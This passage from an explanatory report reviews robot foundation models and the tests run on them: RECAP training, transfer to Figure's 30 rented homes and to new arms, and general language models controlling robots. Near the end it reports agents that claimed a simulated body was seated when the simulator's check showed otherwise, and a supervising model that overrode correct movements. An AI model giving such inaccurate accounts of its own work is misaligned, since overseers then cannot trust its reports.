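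For difficult tasks, the researchers also strengthen the labels' effect. At each step from noise to movement, the model computes one direction with the labels and one without. It multiplies the difference by 1.3 to 2.2 and adds the result to the direction with labels. The labels still don't guarantee the behavior they describe. "Mistake: false" makes the movements resemble those from segments without mistakes, but the robot can still drop the shirt.

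### Practice after imitation

A model that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations, and its small errors accumulate. Reinforcement learning lets it learn from its own attempts, using a reward that measures how well they went. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to a VLA with a method called RECAP.

The robot first attempts the task many times. People record whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function V, then learns to estimate from the images and the instruction how much longer the robot will need to finish. The researchers use it to judge each movement by its advantage:

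A(o_t, a_t) = r_t + … + r_{t+N−1} + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t).

Here r is the reward at each step, and N is the number of steps until the next estimate. Suppose the reward is −1 per step, and the value function estimates that folding a shirt will take another 600 steps, so V = −600. If the robot works for 50 steps and the estimate falls to 500 steps, the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = +50, so the robot did better than expected. If it instead crumples the shirt during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 700, the advantage is −50 − 700 + 600 = −150.

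If the advantage is above a threshold for the task, the training example gets the text "Advantage: positive". Otherwise it gets "Advantage: negative". The VLA trains on all the examples, and the robot then works with the positive label in its prompt. The method resembles π0.7's quality labels, except that a network grades the examples. More common kinds of reinforcement learning adjust a model using the exact probability of the action it took, which is hard to obtain from flow matching.

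According to Amin and colleagues, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours, and another folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. But the team had trained a separate copy of the model for each task, so the more reliable models were specialists again. π0.7 partly reverses this. It is a single model, trained partly on the specialists' attempts, and it roughly matches their performance.

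### Slow and fast layers

Figure's humanoids have to balance on legs, unlike the robots in π0.7's tests, so Helix 02 has a separate balance layer beneath the slow layer that sets goals and the fast layer that sets joint targets.

Figure has explained how the upper two layers worked together in the original Helix, which controlled only the upper body. The slow layer was a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters that ran seven to nine times a second. It condensed the scene and the instruction into a list of numbers, called a latent vector, and stored it in memory. The fast layer, with 80 million parameters, combined the latest vector with its own, newer images. Neither layer waited for the other, and the fast one issued about 25 commands for every new vector. Engineers built the resulting lag into the training so that the fast layer learned to work with slightly outdated vectors. They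 also trained both layers together, so movement errors during training led to adjustments in the slow layer too.

In Helix 02, the middle layer controls the legs as well as the arms, and it receives images from palm cameras of objects hidden from the head camera. The slow layer still passes goals to the middle layer as latent vectors.

The bottom layer learned to balance in simulation, where falls do no damage. Figure began with over 1,000 hours of human motion and converted it to the robot's joints. In the simulator, the network controls a body that has weight and can tip over, and reinforcement learning strengthens whatever brings its movements closer to the human ones. A simple reward would be r = exp(−‖q − q*‖²), where q is the robot's set of joint angles and q* the recorded one. The reward is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the pose moves away from the target. A robot that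 falls over can't match a person who is walking, so it has to learn balance to earn the reward. With human motion as the target, the engineers didn't have to design separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching.

No simulator gets friction or motor strength exactly right, so Figure runs more than 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varies their properties at random, a technique called domain randomisation. If the network can balance in all of them, it should also be able to balance with the real robot's friction and motor strength. An hour in every environment adds up to nearly 23 years of practice. Domain randomisation probably works better for balance than for handling dishes, because the balance layer receives no images and mostly has to cope with the robot's own body and the floor, which are easier to simulate than wet plates and cloth.

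Google DeepMind divides the work in Gemini Robotics 2 by the kind of decision. An embodied reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, handles conversation with people, plans the steps and sends them to a separate VLA. It also monitors the result and retries any step that fails. The VLA converts images and language into motor commands, and Parada writes that it can control a whole humanoid "from feet to fingertips". Engineers can put checks between the two models, for instance by limiting which steps the reasoning model may send. Figure's layers exchange latent vectors, which are harder to check because people can't read them.

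### Models that also predict what will happen

A VLA can learn which movement people made in a situation without learning what the movement will do to the scene. World-action models learn to predict future images along with the actions. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, write the possible objectives as probabilities. With o for the current observation, ℓ for the instruction, a for the next actions and z for the future images in compressed form, they are:

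- imitation, p(a | o, ℓ), which is what a standard VLA learns
- video generation, p(z | o, ℓ)
- inverse dynamics, p(a | o, z, ℓ), meaning which actions would lead to these images
- forward dynamics, p(z | o, a, ℓ), meaning which images these actions would lead to

Some designs predict the video first and then look for actions that would produce it, while others choose the actions first or generate both together. π0.7 resembles the video-first designs when it uses subgoal images, but these are static images from a separate model, and π0.7 can work without them.

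Tang and colleagues used the same framework to build several versions of a robot model, which they tested in simulation. On tasks with altered cameras, lighting or layouts, versions whose action part could read the predicted video succeeded about 15 percentage points more often than matched versions that couldn't. On a benchmark without such changes, the versions that could read the video did 2 to 4 points worse. Another comparison they cite found that world-action models were generally more robust than VLAs to noise, lighting and new layouts, but slower.

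They then tampered with the predicted video while the robot was working. Mixing noise into the predicted frames, at up to half strength, changed the actions by less than 1%. Reversing the order of the frames reduced success on the altered tasks by 24 to 32 points. The robot's actions evidently depend on the order of events in the prediction, but not on most of the visible detail. The video is therefore a poor explanation of why the robot moved as it did, even if it looks convincing.

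### What an inspector can read

An inspector in a welding cell can find the instruction or wiring that stops the arm when the gate opens, but π0.7 contains nothing comparable that specifies what the robot will not do. Its parameters jointly determine the probability of each movement, and training only made the recorded movements more probable given the prompts that accompanied them. If the robot has never handed a knife to a child, the reason may be that no recording resembled that situation.

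A person can read π0.7's subtask text and could stop the robot if they saw "give the knife to the child". But a harmless-looking subtask such as "put the knife in the drawer" doesn't show whether the blade will pass close to somebody's arm. The subgoal images don't show this either, because they depict a future scene and not the path to it.

The older programs were also hard to inspect. Figure says that Helix 02's balance layer replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written C++, and few people could have predicted the robot's behaviour by reading all of them. But an inspector could have searched the code for a limit on joint speed, checked its value and changed it. The network that replaced the code has no parameter that an inspector could identify as the speed limit.

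Developers therefore put prohibitions outside the VLA. Google DeepMind (2026) recommends combining its on-device VLA with an embodied reasoning model that handles high-level semantic safety, meaning rules that depend on what things are and what they mean to people. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that this model stopped a humanoid when a person was nearby and let it resume once the area was clear. An inspector can read the instruction given to the reasoning model, but the model is also a neural network, so the inspector can't tell from its parameters whether it will always follow that instruction. An inspector can check a conventional program that caps the speed of every joint, but such a program can't distinguish a child from a chair.

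For everything else, the inspector must rely on tests. If a robot completes n independent trials without breaking a rule, the 95% upper confidence limit on its violation rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a violation, the true rate could still be one in 1,000, and that limit applies only to homes and tasks like those tested.

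## How well do these models cope with unfamiliar places, objects, tasks and bodies?

Developers test robot models with places, objects, tasks or bodies that were missing from their training data. Roboticists call success in these tests transfer. They call a test zero-shot if the model had no training data for the new elements, but usually only one or two elements are new. For example, a robot tested in an unfamiliar house may already have folded thousands of towels elsewhere. Epoch AI reports that most demonstrations show robots fine-tuned, or given extra training, for specific tasks in specific settings, and advises against assuming transfer that nobody has shown.

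### Training data for new homes

In 2025, Physical Intelligence left out parts of π0.5's training data one at a time to test which ones the model needed. The data included about 400 hours from the same kind of wheeled robot the company used in its tests. The rest came from other robot bodies, from stationary robots in many other homes, and from web data consisting of captions, questions about pictures and exercises in finding objects.

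Physical Intelligence measured how often the robot followed the instruction (the follow rate) and how often it succeeded. "Familiar" in the table means within the range of the training data.

| Training data | Follow rate, familiar | Success rate, familiar | Follow rate, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 86% | 83% | 94% |
| Without web data | 86% | 82% | 80% |
| Without other robot bodies | 74% | 67% | 67% |
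| Without stationary robots in other homes | 66% | 57% | 33% |

Leaving out web data made almost no difference in familiar cases, but in unfamiliar ones it raised the share of instructions the robot failed to follow from 6% to 20%. This makes sense if web data mainly teaches the model what things are called, because the robot recordings already cover familiar things.

The data from stationary robots mattered most, even though those robots, unlike the test robot, never drove around a room. Without that data, the follow rate in unfamiliar cases fell from 94% to 33%. A model can apparently learn about the variety of homes from one robot and use it on another. But leaving out a source also makes the dataset smaller, so these tests can't separate the effect of less variety from the effect of less data.

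The full model followed instructions more often in unfamiliar cases than in familiar ones, presumably because the unfamiliar instructions were easier in other ways. The two columns are therefore better for comparing versions of the model than for measuring how much unfamiliarity reduces performance.

### Thirty rented homes

Figure ran the largest recent test of robots in new places. In September 2026, the company rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had its humanoid robots tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds, using a new model, Helix 2.5. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, said the robots were working "without any new training".

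The homes were new to the model, but it had been trained on the chores. 박정환 (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, a detailed summary on a Korean programmers' forum, explains that Figure fine-tuned the model separately for each chore with data from other places. This produced three specialised versions of one base model, and Figure used each version unchanged in all the homes. The robot worked with the sofas, beds and folding surfaces it found there, but Figure supplied the toys, towels and bedding, which it had set aside before the experiments. An AI model checked that none of these items appeared in the fine-tuning data, and people reviewed the result.

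According to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), Figure set the scoring rules before the tests and gave no credit for a partly finished chore. The robot had to put all of 13 to 15 scattered toys into a basket, with up to a minute for each. It had to fold each towel in at most three minutes, with the four corners within an inch of each other. For the bed, both pillows and both upper corners of the duvet had to reach the top third of the mattress, and the duvet had to be smooth. A trial counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

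Figure ran 140 trials of each chore with Helix 2.5, which had first trained on Index, Figure's dataset of human activity. It ran another 140 of each with a version that had the same design and fine-tuning but started from random parameters. The evaluations were blind. The first two columns of results in the table are from Figure's chart, as 박정환 reproduces it. The last two give the success rate per item that would produce those results if the robot succeeded or failed at each item independently, counting 14 toys, four towels, and two pillows and two duvet corners.

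| Chore | Without Index | With Index | Per item, without | Per item, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folding towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) | 54% | 89% |
| Collecting toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) | 81% | 94% |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) | 58% | 91% |
| All three | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) | | |

(Figure's text gives 9% for the version without Index and its chart 8%. The counts come to 8.3%.)

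Collecting toys had the lowest success rate, probably because the robot had 14 chances to fail instead of four, and not because toys are harder to handle than duvets. For the same reason, the effect of pretraining looks larger for the whole chore than for a single toy. Success at the whole chore rose eightfold, while the implied success rate per toy rose from 81% to 94%. The whole-chore rate matters to an owner who wants a clear floor, while the per-toy rate is more useful to an engineer trying to improve the grasp.

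If all 420 trials were independent, the 95% margin of error on the 56% would be about 5 percentage points. But trials in the same home share its lighting, floor and furniture. If each home had 14 trials with a modest correlation of 0.2 between them, the margin would be about 9 points. The gap between 8% and 56% is far larger than either margin.

The cause of the gap is less clear. The weaker version started from random parameters, which makes it an unusually low baseline. Most robot models, including Figure's own previous model, Helix 02, start from a network that has already learned from images and text. The experiment therefore shows that pretraining on human activity is much better than no pretraining, but not that it is better than the usual pretraining on images and text.

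The chores were also not new to the base model. 凤凰网's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that no single test chore made up more than 1.90% of the Index data used for pretraining. Even that small share could be many hours of data, because the dataset grows by 35 minutes of human experience every second, according to Fox's *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (2026). At that rate, 1.90% of one week's additions would be about 6,700 hours. The model may therefore have learned from many people folding towels, though never those towels in those homes.

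Figure trained its older model, Helix 02, on data from the place where it would work. According to 凤凰网, Helix 2.5 matched that model's success rate with half as much fine-tuning data, even though every home was new to it. If the comparison is fair, a robot trained for the site failed about as often as one new to it, so much of Helix 02's difficulty must have come from the chore itself rather than from an unfamiliar room.

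These are company figures, and Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that they have had no independent peer review. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics isn't solved. The success rate also counts all failures equally, so the 183 failed trials with Helix 2.5 could include both a towel folded an inch and a half out of line and a robot that somebody had to stop before it hurt a person.

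### Unusual instructions

Physical Intelligence tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that weren't in its training data. The robot had to follow three to six instructions in each of 14 scenarios, which involved rearranging things, using the furniture and wiping up spills. Ai and colleagues report a high success rate, well above those of π0.5 and π0.6. They count the share of instructions followed, which is a more lenient measure than Figure's. A robot that follows four out of five instructions scores 80% on this measure and zero on Figure's.

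It is hard to test whether a robot follows instructions when the scene is tidy. If a spoon is the only thing on the table, a robot that ignores the words "pick up the spoon" may pick it up anyway. The researchers therefore used cluttered scenes and unusual wording. All the models did well with "pick up the spoon". π0.7 did much better than the older models with "pick up the object I would use to eat soup", and better still with generated subgoal images.

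In two tests, the robot also had to do the opposite of what the training data showed. In the first, it had to clear a table by putting dishes in the bin and rubbish in a tub, although robots in the recordings always did the reverse. The older models struggled, apparently because the scene triggered a trained habit that overrode the instruction. π0.7 could usually do it. In the second test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the recordings only showed food going the other way. The subgoal images were critical here. The image generator was trained on web data as well as robot data, so it could draw food in a fridge, and π0.7 then only had to find movements that led to the picture.

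These reversals are a good way to distinguish understanding from habit, and they would be useful in more evaluations. Seeing a robot do the normal thing in a normal kitchen gives little evidence about whether it would obey an instruction to stop doing it.

### The air fryer

New tasks are a harder test than new homes, because the robot has to produce movements that nobody deliberately taught it. π0.7 could do some short new tasks from the instruction alone. Ai and colleagues list pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a rice cooker, spinning a desk fan and wiping a pair of headphones with a cloth. They had collected no robot data for these tasks.

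Longer tasks needed step-by-step coaching. Cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer takes up to five minutes and has several stages, and the researchers say that simply asking π0.7 to do it would not work. The robot succeeded when a person gave it one instruction at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". With coaching, it also emptied an air fryer and toasted a bagel. The older models did very poorly under the same coaching because they often failed to follow the individual instructions.

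The coach chooses the steps and their order, sees when each one is finished, and decides what to do if one goes wrong. π0.7 produces the movement for each step, although it has no recordings of the task on that appliance. This is a form of transfer, but it covers only part of what a person does when they use a new air fryer.

The team then trained a second model on the coaching sessions to give the instructions in the coach's place. With this model, the robot did five such tasks by itself about as well as with a live coach. Nobody had to steer the robot's arms to make new recordings, which could save a lot of work. But the system had by then been trained on those tasks, so the autonomous runs no longer tested zero-shot performance.

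It is also unclear how new the air fryer was to π0.7. Ai and colleagues had no robot recordings of these tasks, but similar appliances appeared in other contexts in their videos of people and in datasets from outside the company. A sceptic could say that π0.7 had already learned to pull out a drawer by its handle, put a vegetable in a container and push a drawer shut, and that using an air fryer only requires doing these in sequence.

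The researchers largely accept this objection. They write that their dataset is so large that it is hard in practice to determine which tasks are truly unseen, since a related skill may be in the data under another label or as part of another job. They did keep recordings of robots attempting the generalisation tests out of the training data, which rules out the most obvious kind of leak. They use "generalisation" to mean recombining familiar skills, and they argue that it makes little practical difference whether a behaviour is truly new or a new combination of old parts, because in both cases the user can ask for the task without collecting data for it.

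This is a convincing defence of the result, since people also use a new air fryer by recombining things they know. The claim that the difference has no practical importance is less convincing. If π0.7 succeeds by recombining skills, it will fail at tasks that require a skill it lacks. Its developers can't easily tell which tasks those are, for the same reason that they can't tell which tasks are unseen, so an owner would find out by trying them.

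One of their experiments does show that variety in the data matters. They retrained one copy of the model without the 20% of the robot data that had the most diverse tasks, and a control copy without a random 20%. The first copy did much worse than the control on short new tasks, although both had the same amount of data. This separates the effect of variety from that of quantity, which the tests with π0.5 couldn't do. A more direct test of the sceptic's claim would be to remove only the recordings most similar to the air fryer task and see whether the robot could still be coached through it.

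Across all these tests, Ai and colleagues put the success rate at 60% to 80% for new tasks and new combinations of task and robot, and often above 90% for familiar tasks.

### A shirt on the wrong arms

Most of Physical Intelligence's recordings of folding laundry come from a pair of small, light arms at one edge of a table. The researchers tested π0.7 on folding shirts with two UR5e arms, an industrial model that is much longer and heavier. These arms stand at the sides of the table, have differently shaped grippers, and take 20 commands a second instead of 50, so one action chunk of 50 commands covers 2.5 seconds of movement instead of 1 second.

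The joint angles that fold a shirt with the small arms would be useless on the large ones, and the grasp has to change too. On the small arms, human operators often tilt the gripper to press the cloth against the table before lifting it. On the larger UR5e arms, π0.7 lowered the gripper vertically onto the cloth, which suits their position better. The researchers had no recordings of anyone folding laundry that way on those arms.

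To judge the result, the researchers asked ten people to fold a shirt by teleoperating the UR5e. All were among the company's most experienced 2% of operators, with an average of 375 hours of teleoperation, but none had folded a shirt with that robot before.

| | Share of the task completed | Shirts folded successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Ten expert operators | 90.9% | 80.6% |
| π0.7 | 85.6% | 80% |

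The comparison is clever because it shows how difficult the change of arms is in itself. If experts had folded every shirt, 80% would look mediocre. But it doesn't show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person, or even as well as these operators would after a week's practice. They were making their first attempts, with controls they found harder to use on the UR5e than on the smaller robot, and would presumably have improved.

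The arms weren't new to π0.7 either. Its training data included other tasks on a pair of UR5e arms, such as putting a bag in a backpack. It also included data on shirts, but none that combined shirts with those arms. So this is evidence that a skill can transfer between two bodies in the training data, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform with a body it has never controlled.

On easier tasks too, the difficulty grows with the difference between the bodies. π0.5, π0.6 and π0.7 could all set a table on a robot that had no recordings of the task, when several other kinds of robot did. When the recordings came only from the large arms and the test was on the small ones, π0.5 did very poorly, but π0.6 still did well. In the hardest of these tests, a one-armed robot had to put a shirt in a bag, and the recordings came only from two-armed robots. Their operators had used one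 arm to hold the bag open and the other to put the shirt in. π0.7 used the test robot's single, taller arm to drop the shirt in from above, and it did clearly better than the older models.

Developers still collect data for a completely new body. Google DeepMind's on-device model needs a few hours of retraining, which may be acceptable for a factory that buys 50 identical robots, since it has to retrain only once. Retraining would be a bigger problem if a robot's gripper wore down or somebody replaced a damaged hand with a different type, because the robot would need new examples before anyone could rely on it again.

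### Moving the camera

Researchers outside these companies have mostly tested models that anyone can download, often with changes smaller than a move to a new house. The carrot-and-plate trials by Gao and colleagues are an example.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a similar but larger test in a simulator for *LIBERO-Plus*. They took models that succeeded about 95% of the time on a standard set of tasks and changed one condition at a time, including the camera's viewpoint, the robot's starting pose, the layout of the objects, the lighting and the wording of the instruction. Modest changes could cut success to below 30%. Changing the viewpoint or the starting pose reduced success the most, and changing the lighting reduced it less.

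The reason is probably geometric. If a camera 1 m from a cup turns by 5°, the cup shifts in the image as much as if it had been moved about 9 cm sideways. A model trained with only one camera position can learn a fixed relation between places in the image and movements of the arm, and turning the camera makes that relation wrong for every object on the table. A dimmer lamp changes the colours in the image but not where objects appear. An unusual starting pose causes a different problem, because the demonstrations may all begin from the same pose and never show how to reach the cup from anywhere else.

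Changing the wording of the instructions made little difference. Further tests showed that the models were largely ignoring the instructions, because the scene alone was enough to identify the task. Physical Intelligence's reversed tasks detect this fault, which a benchmark that only rephrases a familiar instruction will miss.

These results show that a model can score 95% on a standard test and still fail when somebody bumps the camera. They aren't a reliable guide to how π0.7 or Helix 2.5 will perform, because the simulated models had learned from a narrow set of demonstrations, while the companies train on recordings from many rooms and, in Physical Intelligence's case, many robots. A humanoid's head camera also moves whenever the robot does, so its model has to cope with changing viewpoints from the start.

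*RoboArena*, by Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues (2025), tests models on real robot arms. Evaluators at seven academic institutions choose their own tasks and settings, so developers can't prepare for a known test. For each task, an evaluator runs two models without knowing which is which and says which did better. The researchers used more than 600 of these comparisons to rank seven models. Pertsch, Finn and Levine also co-wrote the π0.7 paper, so the researchers are not all outsiders, but the blind comparisons make it difficult to favour one model.

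A ranking of this kind can show that one model is better than another across many laboratories, but the best of the seven models may still fail most of the time.

### Why 80% may not be better than 56%

π0.7's 80% on shirts and Helix 2.5's 56% on chores don't show that π0.7 copes better with the unfamiliar, because the two tests differed in both the work and what was new. Figure's robot had to walk around a new home, with new objects, and finish up to 15 items in a row. Physical Intelligence's arms folded a shirt at a table, and what was new was the combination of arm and task.

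The choice of scoring method alone can greatly change the reported result. Given the per-item estimate above, Figure could have described the same toy trials as 94% success at picking up toys or as 40% success at tidying living rooms. Physical Intelligence reports success rates for some tests, the share of a task completed for others, and the share of instructions followed for the kitchens and bedrooms.

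Companies also decide which tasks to test and which results to publish, and they know their robots well enough to choose tasks of a suitable difficulty. Differences within an experiment are still informative, even if the absolute results depend on the choice of task. Figure's comparison with and without Index is one example, because everything except the pretraining stayed the same, and Physical Intelligence's comparison with human operators is another.

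Independent evaluators have less reason than developers to overstate a model's performance, but they can only test what they can run. RoboArena uses one standard type of arm, so it can't test a model built to control Figure's whole humanoid. Simulated benchmarks can include thousands of variations, but a simulated towel doesn't behave quite like a real one.

A fair comparison would test both companies' robots in the same homes, with the same toys and towels, and have someone independent of both companies reset the rooms and score the trials. Figure's written rules would be a reasonable starting point if the scorer also recorded why each trial failed and how often a person had to step in.

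## Can a general language model control a robot?

The models in the last section all learned from recordings of movement. General language models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini learned mostly from text and images. They can plan a chore and answer questions about a photograph. If those abilities were enough to control a robot, developers could avoid a lot of data collection.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve such models for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Six were versions of Claude, and the other six came from four other developers.

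### Six bodies and four kinds of control

Three of the bodies were simulated toy systems: a pendulum that falls over unless the controller keeps correcting it, a hopping robot, and a pair of pinball flippers that must keep a ball in the air. The researchers invented the flipper game so that it could not have been in any model's training data. The other three were simulations of real robots: the four-legged Unitree Go2 with 12 degrees of freedom, the Unitree G1 humanoid with 29, and a Franka Panda arm with seven. The team also tried some models on a physical Go2.

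| Kind of control | What the language model produces | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | one command at a time | a torque for each leg joint |
| Written code | a Python program that turns sensor readings into commands | a program that keeps the pendulum upright |
| Training | a reward, a network and a training schedule, which yield a new policy | up to four hours of simulated practice at standing up |
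| Supervision | instructions or corrections for a policy trained beforehand | a walking speed, or a change to a proposed arm movement |

Berman and colleagues combined the normalised scores for every body and task, except walking with a pretrained policy, into a composite. Claude Opus 4, the oldest Claude model in the study, scored 0.115, and Claude Mythos Preview scored highest, at 0.389. The composite averages measures as different as balancing time and finished kitchen tasks, so it isn't a success rate. It also hides the main finding, that a model's score depended as much on the body and the kind of control as on the model.

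### Too slow to stay upright

Direct control of the legged robots requires about 83 decisions a second. Without extended reasoning, the language models made one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is 200 to 400 times too slow and leaves enough time between commands for a robot to fall over.

The researchers therefore paused the simulator while a model computed its next command, so the results for the toys and the legged robots are an approximate upper bound. They show what the models might do if they were fast enough.

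Even with the pauses, direct control mostly failed. Claude Opus 4.6 could keep the quadruped balanced but couldn't make it stand up. The models did better when they wrote code to control the robot, which also largely avoids the speed problem because the finished program runs without the language model. Several models wrote programs that balanced the quadruped for nearly two seconds, which the researchers consider long enough to show stable balance. But in tests where the quadruped sometimes started on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to stand.

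No model ever got the humanoid to stand up from a collapsed position, but the newer Claude models were better than the older ones at keeping it balanced when it started upright.

On the toy tasks, nearly all the models did worse when they trained a policy than when they wrote a program. Training involves more choices that depend on each other, such as what to reward and how to set up the practice environment. GPT-5.4 was an exception in the flipper game, where it was the only model that consistently trained a competent policy.

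Much of the progress between generations on these tasks came from learning after a failure. Old and new models did about equally well on first attempts, with Mythos Preview's attempts at the pendulum as the main exception, but the newer models improved much more on later tries. Failed tries do little harm in a simulator, but a real humanoid's first few falls could break the robot or hurt somebody.

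### The arm and the cursor

The researchers didn't pause the simulator for the robot arm, because an arm bolted to a table doesn't fall over while a model computes. The tasks came from a standard set of simulated kitchen jobs, such as putting a plate on a stove. The model received camera images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, but not the positions of the objects. It replied with seven numbers that specified the gripper's movement, so even here it didn't have to work out the angle of each joint.

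Mythos Preview had the highest success rate, 5.5% (11 of 200 trials). Many models never succeeded. The newer models more often reached, touched and grasped the right object, but they usually failed at a later stage.

The researchers gave the models a cursor, a small red cross that they could move around the gripper camera's image to find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on a subset of ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and labelled outlines of the objects hardly helped, although they contained similar information. Working out where the object was relative to the gripper was apparently a large part of the difficulty. There were other difficulties too, since Mythos Preview still failed in about two thirds of the trials with the cursor.

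Models had similar trouble with location when they steered the quadruped through a pretrained walking policy, which controlled the legs. They could do simple navigation, and a compass reading in text helped in every configuration tested. In informal runs on the physical Go2, no model completed a loop of the office corridors. They missed turnings, or reported that they had entered a corridor when they hadn't. Opus 4.6 judged that a bin directly ahead was safely to the left, and the robot dragged it for a couple of metres. Grok 4.1 Fast steered the robot towards a glass door that reflected the table it was looking for, until somebody stopped the robot.

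### When supervision does harm

A language model could leave the movements to a VLA and intervene only when something goes wrong. Berman and colleagues tested this with MolmoAct, a VLA that proposed each movement of a robot arm. The language model could accept, change or replace each proposal.

All the language models did much better when MolmoAct proposed movements that they could override than when they controlled the robot directly. But on the 40 standard tasks, they all did worse than MolmoAct alone. The best models kept most of MolmoAct's performance, while the older ones lost most of it. Mythos Preview did worse than the older Opus 4.5 and 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often, including when the proposed movement would have worked.

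The researchers then made three new tasks that MolmoAct couldn't do. On these, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 did somewhat better than MolmoAct alone, and Mythos Preview was the only model to solve a significant portion. The older Claude models followed MolmoAct's proposals about as often as they had on the familiar tasks, even though these were now wrong. These results come from only 36 trials per model.

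A short calculation shows why the same supervisor can be harmful on familiar tasks and useful on new ones. Suppose the VLA succeeds in a share p of trials. The supervisor spoils a share s of those successes and rescues a share r of the failures. The combined success rate is

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r.

With p = 90%, s = 10% and r = 50%, the success rate with the supervisor is 81% + 5% = 86%, so the supervisor lowers the success rate from 90% even though it rescues half of the failures. If p = 0, there are no successes to spoil, and anything the supervisor rescues is a gain. A supervisor for a good VLA therefore mainly has to avoid intervening when the VLA would succeed without it.

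Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, trained a language model to do this. Their model doesn't edit movements. It only changes the instruction that the VLA receives, which is difficult because two instructions with the same meaning can lead to very different movements. The researchers started from descriptions of what the robot was doing at each moment in a video. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite each series of descriptions in 16 ways, tried the versions on the robot, and measured the improvement

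Δ = success rate with the new wording − success rate with the original instruction.

The researchers trained a small steering model on the best versions. A second component learned to predict Δ from the first camera image and the task, and the system steers only if the prediction is above a threshold. They set the threshold so that only 10% of the predictions for cases where steering had done harm exceeded it.

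In simulation, a system that steered whenever the predicted improvement wasn't negative did so in 39% of the cases where steering would be harmful. The threshold reduced this to 9%. The overall success rate was 71% when the model always steered and 76% with the threshold. In 30 trials of a sorting task on a real arm, the steering model raised the success rate of MolmoAct2, another VLA, from 40% to 77%.

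So supervision can help even on tasks the VLA sometimes does alone, at least when the supervisor has practised with that VLA. The 10% limit holds only in conditions similar to those used to set the threshold, which is a serious restriction for a robot in an unfamiliar home. Steering also can't add a missing skill. Jeong and colleagues point out that no wording will make a robot pour from a cup if its VLA has only learned to pick things up and put them down.

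### Newer models in the Embodied Agent Arena

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including several newer than any in Anthropic's study. Its Embodied Agent Arena has 1,000 cases in five domains. In geometry, the model estimates values such as depth and camera position. In spatial reasoning, it answers questions such as which object is to a person's left. In affordance, it marks the part of an object to hold or use. In the other two domains, task planning and manipulation, it must complete tasks in a simulated environment.

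The table gives success rates for six of the ten models in three of the domains.

| Model | Spatial reasoning | Task planning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.5% | 48.4% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 71.6% | 70.1% | 44.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 80.3% | 41.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 63.7% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 51.6% | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 68.9% | 36.9% | 9.3% |

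Qwen 3.8 Max did almost as well as GPT-6 Astra on spatial questions but completed less than a quarter as many manipulation tasks, so the ability to locate objects in a picture is evidently not enough for manipulating them.

The ranking of the top three models in manipulation is weak evidence of which is best, because each model tried each of the 182 tasks only once, which gives a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. On one set of tasks, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could also take up to 40 turns, while GPT-6 Astra could take only 20. Fable's score counts nine tasks with missing records as failures.

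The models in the Arena called ready-made motions or skills rather than controlling joints, and they often had helper functions that located objects or suggested grasps. In one set of ten tasks, the interface provided complete pick-and-place actions, and Opus 5.5 succeeded at all ten. On five longer household activities, such as tidying a bedroom and chopping an onion, every model failed every time.

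### Stopping too early

Some failures occurred after the model had apparently done everything right. None of the ten models succeeded at any of the eight tasks in which a simulated body had to find a seat and sit on it. In seven of them, Gemini 4 Argon brought the body within 20 cm of the seat and gave the command to sit. In one task with a couch, both Gemini and DeepSeek stopped after reporting that the body was seated, but according to the simulator's check, it wasn't. The records don't show which part of the posture or contact was wrong.

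Handling objects led to similar errors. DeepSeek once moved the gripper to within 2.8 mm of its target above a ball, but four later checks showed that the gripper wasn't holding the ball, which had shifted. In the same task, Opus 5.5 confirmed its grasp before moving on, and succeeded. In another task, DeepSeek washed a bar of soap and put it in the bathtub, but the task required the tub's basin, which the simulator treats as a separate place.

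Such errors add up over a sequence. In one set of tasks, the models had to reach five goals in order. Across 100 attempts, they reached the first goal 60 times, the second 40, the third 25, the fourth 18 and the fifth nine. A constant 62% chance of success at each goal would produce roughly the same results, although the totals combine strong and weak models. Errors in the models' code weren't the main obstacle. Of the 65 attempts with a code error, 62 later ran code successfully, but only three of those reached all five goals.

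### What reasoning adds

General reasoning seems to help a robot choose what to do, but it supplies little of the skill needed to do it. If motor skill came from reasoning, a larger reasoning budget should improve movement, but it made little difference for most of the models that Berman and colleagues tested, and it made the newer models worse on the toy tasks. A larger budget did help GPT-5.4 control legged robots and Mythos Preview steer the quadruped through its walking policy.

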